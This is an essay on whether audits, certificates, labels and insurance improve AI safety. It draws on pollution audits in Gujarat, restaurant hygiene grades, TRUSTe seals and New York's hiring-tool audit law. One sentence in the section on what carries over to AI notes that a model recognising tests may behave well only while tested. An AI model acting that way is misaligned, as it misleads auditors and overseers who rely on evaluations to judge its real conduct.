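Han and colleagues repeat the common objection that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to enter a market and helps a few large companies dominate it. Fixed costs are the main reason. A $500,000 audit takes half the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.05% for one that earns $1 billion. Cihon and colleagues note that in some studies of certification in other industries, companies with higher revenues tended to make more substantial changes because they could afford to. A certificate might therefore partly reflect a company's wealth.

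Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. Illinois, for example, applies its audit duty only to developers with revenues above $500 million. This makes sense for rules about frontier AI, since few small companies can afford to train such models, but less sense for hiring tools, because a company with ten employees can sell software that screens a million applicants. It would be better to lower such a vendor's compliance costs through subsidised audits or shared test data than to exempt it.

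A certificate can also help small companies. A buyer who can't judge safety may choose a famous brand, reasoning that a large company has more to lose from a scandal. A certificate gives an unknown company with a good product another way to reassure that buyer.

The effect of a standard also depends on which companies must meet it. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard for the vendor alone eliminates most of the vendor's profit, while suitable standards for both the vendor and the developer whose model it adapts increase that profit. Vendors are often much smaller than these developers, so exempting the developer can hurt small companies more than regulating it does.

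### Effort that shifts to what the standard measures

A standard can reduce safety even when developers meet it honestly, if they meet it by neglecting something else. Suppose five of a developer's ten safety engineers train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and the other five train it to admit when it doesn't know something. If a certificate measures only refusals, the developer might assign nine engineers to refusals and one to honesty.

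Suppose the benefit in each area is the square root of the number of engineers, so each additional engineer helps less than the last. If a developer with five engineers in each area moves four of them to refusals, the total benefit falls from √5 + √5, or about 4.5, to √9 + √1, or 4. If the developer instead hires four more engineers to work on refusals, the total rises to √9 + √5, or about 5.2. A certificate can therefore raise the score it measures in both cases, but the chatbot improves overall only when the developer hires more engineers.

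Cihon and colleagues describe a related problem, the "waterbed effect", in which meeting one standard makes something else worse. Their example is an AI system that needs more computing power to meet a performance standard and so uses more energy. They suggest relying less on rigid rules and more on changing a company's culture, so that its staff do the right thing in situations the rules didn't foresee. This could help, but assessors can measure how often a system refuses requests far more easily than they can measure culture. A company could hold ethics workshops and publish a statement of its values without changing its products, so criteria about culture make false passes more likely.

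A better response is to measure more things and not tell developers in advance which ones will count. If the certifier picked one of the two areas at random after the developer had finished its work, and failed any chatbot that did badly in it, a developer that neglected honesty would run a 50% risk of failure. This works for qualities that somebody knows how to test. For the rest, a regulator could ask for evidence that the developer's spending on unmeasured areas hadn't fallen since the certificate was introduced. Developers could relabel some of that spending, but they would struggle to hide a large shift of staff between teams from an auditor with access to the company.

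## Audits and certificates in other industries

A certificate can in theory raise or lower safety, and its actual effect depends on how auditors, companies and buyers behave. Other industries have used audits, grades and seals for decades. Some of the best evidence of their effects comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers randomly assigned factories to different audit rules.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

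In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the court tried to limit this conflict of interest. Auditors needed a licence, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

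These safeguards didn't work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently reporting readings they hadn't taken.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement. Of 473 plants in two industrial regions, 233 came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones, with chance deciding which. The new rules made four changes:

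- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

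Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules. Only 56% of those readings met the pollution standards, but the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, so they had falsely passed 29% of all readings. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings would have been.

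The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the reform made the same firms report more honestly, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, where it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings that met the standards hardly changed.

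The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was below 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers introduced the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody repeated them. Repeat readings would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. A government that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't expect an 80% reduction. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy mattered, because when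 it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old rules. But every auditor under the new rules got the incentive at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the rise.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. The experiment lasted two years, and they warn that the results might weaken if the people who repeat the readings began to collude with the auditors.

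### Hygiene grades for restaurants

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant it inspected a card with a letter grade. An A required a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B at least 80 and a C at least 70. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in the window. County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results at the door.

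Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Where restaurants had to display the cards, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. With mandatory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Customers were using the grades, which gave owners a reason to earn better ones.

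Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Six months before the grade cards were introduced, a change in the scoring rules had raised scores by 8 points, presumably without making kitchens cleaner. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions, and reported that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This became the study's best-known finding, and officials elsewhere often cited it when proposing their own grades.

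The claim that restaurant grade cards reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) points out that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from one ranch, hit Southern California shortly before the cards were introduced. Cases were already falling by 1996. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original study's method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect.

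Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in a paper with the same title. They still find a decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant one compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider this implausible because the region covers ten counties and the decline began in 1994. The timing supports them, because in their analysis the full effect appears across the region in the first quarter of 1998, when most restaurants in Los Angeles itself hadn't yet received a card.

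The grades may still have prevented illness. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so better study designs can't reliably detect even a large benefit, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a more favourable result from another city. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which remain good evidence that customers respond to a grade they can see.

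A grade's effect also depends on how customers see it. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

If display is voluntary, a missing grade can be hard to interpret. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to have their grades posted online, and restaurants agreed after only 58% of inspections. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post their grades than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove.

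### Trust seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

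| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A user who relied on the seal was therefore more than twice as likely to land on an untrustworthy site. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways.

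Untrustworthy sites had good reasons to apply. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It also earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused, so a bad applicant had little to lose by trying. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent and resist removal. (It had lost its seal by the time Edelman (2006) published an early version of the study.)

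TRUSTe (2006) objected that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, 80 of them untrustworthy, and TRUSTe's review reforms 26 of those. The review has helped, but 5.4% of the certified sites are still untrustworthy. Edelman's data show that the seal was a poor guide to which sites were safe, but not whether certification improved the sites that applied.

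The study has other limits. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't prohibit, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. This difference in standards is a weaker defence of TRUSTe than it seems, because users probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven in an average group of that size. With so few sites, this could be luck, and among more complex sites, the certified ones were estimated to be less trustworthy than the rest, though the difference was not significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, which led to a backlog, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A careful certifier may struggle to attract business when a lenient one offers a similar-looking seal.

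### Certificates for management systems

ISO 14001 covers how an organisation manages its environmental effects, and ISO 9001 covers how it manages quality. Certificates for both, like those for ISO/IEC 42001 in AI, apply to management systems rather than products. Duflo and colleagues note that ISO 14001 has the same weakness as Gujarat's old rules, because the company chooses and pays its auditor.

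Comparing certified factories with uncertified ones doesn't show what effect certification had. Suppose certified factories now emit 80 units of pollution on average and the others emit 100. If the certified factories emitted 80 before they applied, certification identified the cleaner factories without reducing their emissions. If they used to emit 95 while the others stayed at 100, certification might explain the reduction of 15.

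Even if a factory pollutes less after it is certified, the certificate may not be the cause. The company may have sought it because new managers had already decided to clean up, in which case pollution would have fallen anyway. Matching factories by size and industry doesn't solve this problem, because such data don't include the managers' plans. A better study would look at factories that were pressed from outside to get certified. For example, it could compare factories whose largest customer suddenly demanded a certificate with similar factories whose customers didn't.

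Selection can make certificates look better or worse than they are, depending on how hard they are to get and who gains most from having them. Well-run factories may be more eager to apply for ISO 14001, but less trustworthy websites were more likely to have a TRUSTe seal.

### Why the results differed

| Case | Who chose and paid the assessor | Checks on the results | Who used the results | Cost of failure |
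|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Few | A regulator that distrusted them | Closure in theory, but few reports showed a breach |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, using a central fund | Surprise repeats of 20% of readings | The same regulator | Closure or loss of power for the worst polluters |
| Los Angeles restaurants | The county, which sent its own inspectors | New inspections after complaints or at the owner's request | Diners | Lost revenue, or closure for very low scores |
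| TRUSTe | The website | Mainly complaints from users | Web users, who saw only the seal | Very little |
| ISO 14001 | The company | Accreditation bodies review certifiers | Business customers, who see the certificate but not the pollution | Loss of the certificate |

Making a result public isn't always necessary to change behavior, and it isn't enough by itself. Gujarat's audits changed how plants behaved without pressure from shoppers, because a regulator that could shut plants down received more accurate reports. In Los Angeles, much of the pressure came from customers. Anyone could see TRUSTe's seal, but a website that displayed it had little to fear from either TRUSTe or its own users.

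### What carries over to AI

The finding about payment probably applies best to AI. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules, and it won't limit how long a developer can keep the same one. Gujarat licensed its auditors and limited how long a plant could keep one, but the auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. California's register of auditors is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that reputation alone keeps auditors honest, even in markets with only a few large firms, though a well-known AI evaluator does have more reputation to lose than a small auditing firm in Gujarat.

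Repeat checks would suit hiring tools well. A second auditor could recalculate the impact ratio from the same log of decisions, which is easier than returning to a chimney ten days later to repeat a measurement, and should get exactly the same number. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward honest work.

Many ethical requirements can't be measured with an instrument, as pollution can. Suppose two honest auditors judge whether a chatbot manipulates its users, and they disagree about 20% of conversations. If the first auditor's pay depends on matching the second, the first has a reason to predict the second's opinion instead of giving its own. A dishonest auditor could also pass most of the borderline conversations and describe the result as ordinary disagreement. Even exact measurements don't help if the auditors use different fairness criteria, so somebody has to choose a criterion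 before anyone can pay auditors for accuracy.

Surprise checks may also work less well for AI. Gujarat's plants could run their pollution controls on the day they expected their auditors, but the colleges came unannounced. A model that recognises tests can behave well even in a surprise test, so repeat checks should draw on records of real use where possible.

AI products also change faster than factories, so the second auditor may be testing different software from the first. A vendor could keep a copy of the audited version for the second auditor, but testing that copy would only show whether the first audit was accurate, not whether the current version is fair.

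Random assignment of auditors is easier with many companies and many auditors. The Gujarat experiment included 473 plants, and the state had about 40 auditing firms. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and few organisations can evaluate their models, so the same auditors would soon be assigned to the same companies again. An auditor also needs time to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for longer than a year. Hiring tools have more vendors and are simpler to audit, so a regulator could follow the Gujarat rules more closely for them.

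More accurate audits may still change little if penalties are small. In Gujarat, plants just over the pollution limit rarely faced severe penalties and hardly improved. A large AI developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million in Illinois may react more like those plants than like the ones that risked having their electricity cut off.

Hygiene grades affected revenue because the people who read the cards were the ones who would eat the food. Someone who chooses a chatbot will likewise use it themselves, but an employer who chooses a hiring tool is not the person it assesses. A voluntary AI certificate that relies on vendors' statements about themselves is more like TRUSTe's seal, and the vendors with the most to hide may be the most eager to apply for such a certificate.

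The dispute over hospital admissions also matters for measuring the effect of AI rules. Los Angeles introduced its cards after a television exposé, while an unrelated outbreak was fading. Legislators often act after something has gone wrong, and the problem may already be shrinking by then. Researchers need records from several years before a rule takes effect and from similar companies that the rule doesn't cover. Such companies will be hard to find for comparison with the largest AI developers, because Illinois's audit duty will apply to nearly all of the American ones at once.

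## Observed effects of AI audits, labels and buyers' demands

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Researchers have counted the employers that complied and examined the audits they posted, but they still can't say whether the law has made hiring fairer.

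### What the audits measure

Each audit reports an impact ratio for every race and sex category and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

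The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 500 people from Group A and 500 from Group B apply, and 250 from each group score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 70 from Group A and 30 from Group B, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm Eticas sells these audits, point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that an audit may use data from any place and period. They suspect that the data in some published audits didn't come from New York, because of the mix of applicants. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, so its audit may provide little information about its own applicants.

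### Who decides whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each is covered, but it would not be if it used the same tool with weights of 30%, 35% and 35%. The employer itself decides whether its use of a tool is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

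Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested which audits and notices a job seeker could find. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of cleaners or shop assistants.

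A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may have no such tool, or its tool may fall outside the law's definition. It may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or it may email its notices to candidates. But it may also never have heard of the law, be using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or be hiding its audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues could count employers that complied but not employers that should have complied and didn't. They call this result "null compliance".

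Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is perhaps the clearest change in conduct in the study, but it would have helped applicants only if the company's recruiters were fairer than its software.

### Why the published audits may flatter the tools

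Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors in a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then didn't publish the audit.

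An employer has a practical reason to withhold an unfavorable audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. One employer in the study had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It didn't answer the researchers' questions and may have stopped using the tool.

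Selective publication can make the failure rate look much lower than it is. Suppose 100 employers get audits and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 80% of employers with good results publish them and only 10% of the others do, the public sees 40 good audits and 5 bad ones, a failure rate of 11% instead of the true 50%. Nobody knows the real publication rates in New York, so nobody can correct for this.

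A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025) by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts with the earlier, lower figure less than it seems to, because a single report often contains about 30 ratios, and a few low ones can be spread across many audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

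The audits also leave out many people. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. If a tool selects 50% of Group A and 180 of 400 known applicants (45%) from Group B, the ratio of Group B's selection rate to Group A's is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 200 applicants of unknown group, and all of them belonged to Group B, that group's selection rate would be 180 ÷ 600, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

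Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even the lower figure is a reason to distrust a ratio only slightly above 0.8.

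Some audits had more basic faults:

- Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real records, and one such audit relied on scores from a random number generator.
- Impact ratios above 1 appeared in 54% of audits, although the law's definition makes them impossible. Auditors had disagreed about which group to use for comparison.
- Employers sometimes posted audits with identical results for the same vendor's tools, probably because they had used the same underlying analysis.
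- One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

The audit reports don't show how the tools changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some follow-ups seemed to reuse data from the same period, and the reports often gave no version number. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had improved the tool, the applicants had changed or the auditor had used different data.

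The law was also meant to work through job seekers, who could avoid employers with biased tools, but this mechanism looks weak. The trained students often failed to find anything within their half hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports contained enough explanation to guide a candidate's decision. Acting on an audit is also harder than acting on the grade on a Los Angeles restaurant's door, because someone who needs a job would have to find a PDF, interpret a table of ratios and then be willing to give up the application.

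### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was poorly prepared to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. Mayuga also said that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

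In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a partly AI-written news report. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

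The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the independence of the auditors, and how the companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.)

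Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations, and one company could account for several. The agency chose the 32 companies because researchers had already found their published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit, where the worst breaches may be. It does show that two public bodies could read the same documents and reach very different conclusions, as one would expect when a law leaves so much open and the enforcer lacks specialists.

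The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations in the review. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so and rarely did.

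Sam Levine became commissioner in 2026, with a larger budget and a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 is still mainly a prediction, though. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk, and no fine under the law seems to have become public since.

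The city has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A useful study would need data missing from the published audits, such as selection rates for the same tools before and after July 2023, or for the same employers inside and outside the city. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited tools, running each system themselves to check the client's data. This resembles the surprise repeat checks in Gujarat and would make the published figures much more credible.

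### A public audit that preceded large improvements

The best-known evidence that an audit can change AI products comes from researchers with no legal powers. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made far more errors on women with darker skin than on anyone else, and the paper named all three companies.

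Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error rate for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
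| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points at the three named companies. All three then did better than both companies that the first audit had left out. The improvement was largest for the group that the audit had singled out, as one would expect if the companies were responding to it.

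The comparison has a serious gap, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the start. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have been 31% all along, or it might have fallen from, say, 45% without any public criticism. In the second case, part of the improvement at the named companies could reflect progress across the industry. The comparison also covers only five companies, which differed in more than whether the audit had named them. Microsoft, for example, might have improved its software quickly anyway.

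The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company that knew about the test could have improved its software on well-lit pictures of people facing the camera without improving it as much on security footage. A lower error rate also doesn't address the objection that software shouldn't guess gender at all. The study is therefore good evidence that these products improved on the published measure, and suggestive evidence that publicity was a reason.

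We still learn more about products from the study than from the New York audits, largely because of its design. The researchers tested the products themselves, used the same pictures for every company, published the bad results with the good ones, and repeated the test. Under Local Law 144, an employer chooses its own auditor and often the data, and it can replace last year's report at the same web address. A law could copy most of the study's design by requiring the same test of every vendor's tool each year, in addition to the employers' own figures.

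### Whether labels change trust or choices

Unlike public audits, which can embarrass companies, labels and certificates are meant to reward them. Most of the evidence on AI labels comes from asking people what they would do. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Participants said they would trust an AI system more, and be more willing to use it, if it had a certification label. The effect was stronger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data security, but were less sure it could show whether a system performed well.

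Willingness to pay seems to depend on what the label promises. König, Wurster and Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. Their main result is the title of their 2022 paper, *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*. This method is better than asking people directly whether they care about explanations, because they have to weigh explanations against price and other features. But nobody spent any money, and people often choose more virtuously in a survey than in a shop.

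Higher trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. If a certificate raises trust equally in reliable and unreliable medical chatbots, more people will follow the unreliable ones' bad advice. The survey by Scharowski and colleagues couldn't test whether higher trust was deserved, because participants judged descriptions rather than systems with known error rates.

In a study published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi tested a label that discloses the use of AI without certifying quality. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, they marked some news headlines as AI-generated. People rated those headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether a person or an AI had written them. This held for both true and false headlines, so the label changed people's trust without making it more discerning.

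In a better test of a certificate, people would use several systems, some good and some bad, labelled by a certifier with a known error rate. Researchers could then see whether people rely on a system's advice more often when that advice is right. None of the three studies did this, and none observed purchases or followed developers to see whether they changed a product to earn a label. The previous section's findings about restaurants and websites are better evidence about behaviour than these surveys.

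### What buyers ask for

A large customer can demand evidence that an individual user can't. As a small example, Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, not on the vendors that make the tools. Yet 5 of the 19 audit reports that Wright and colleagues had found a month after the law took effect came from vendors, probably because the vendors expected their customers to want audits. So buyers' needs can lead developers to pay for evidence, but the reports don't show whether the vendors also changed their tools.

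Governments are among the largest buyers of AI systems. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and keep monitoring it. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using any system that did not, although senior officials could grant waivers. In December 2025 the office also required contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

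These rules give a vendor a reason to produce evidence, and if it sells the same model to everyone, its private customers may also benefit from any improvement. The effect depends on what the agency accepts as evidence. If a description of the model is enough, the easiest response is to write one. A vendor would have more reason to improve the model if payment depended on results in the agency's own tests, but small agencies may not be able to run them. To measure the effect, researchers could compare a developer's products before and after a rule, or compare products sold to the government with similar products that aren't.

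### Insurance exclusions and cover tied to certificates

Insurers can influence safety by refusing cover or charging more for risky systems. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business liability policies. A company whose policy contains such a clause has to pay those claims itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the system, and, as with fines, liability is a weak deterrent for a company that couldn't pay.

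Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year, the start-up AIUC announced plans to combine a standard for AI agents with audits against it and insurance. An insurer that has to pay for failures has more reason to check quality than a certifier such as TRUSTe, which only collected a fee.

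If insurers offer a discount for certified AI systems, the number of certified systems could rise without any developer improving its system. Suppose an insurer charges $200,000 a year and takes 15%, or $30,000, off for a certified system. A developer whose system would already pass will get certified if the certificate costs less than $30,000, and the system will be no safer than before. A developer that needs $100,000 of repairs to pass won't make them for one year's discount, though it might if it expected to keep the discount for four years or if no insurer would cover it otherwise.

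Insurance also works only for harms that lead to claims. A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer may sue, and the insurer will learn from the case. But applicants rejected by a biased tool rarely learn that it was unfair, so an insurer could charge the tool's vendor a low premium for years.

No published study seems to have measured whether AI procurement rules or AI insurance have made developers' systems safer. Insurers may be the first to have the data, since they could compare claims from certified and uncertified customers. They would also need to know how the systems performed before certification.
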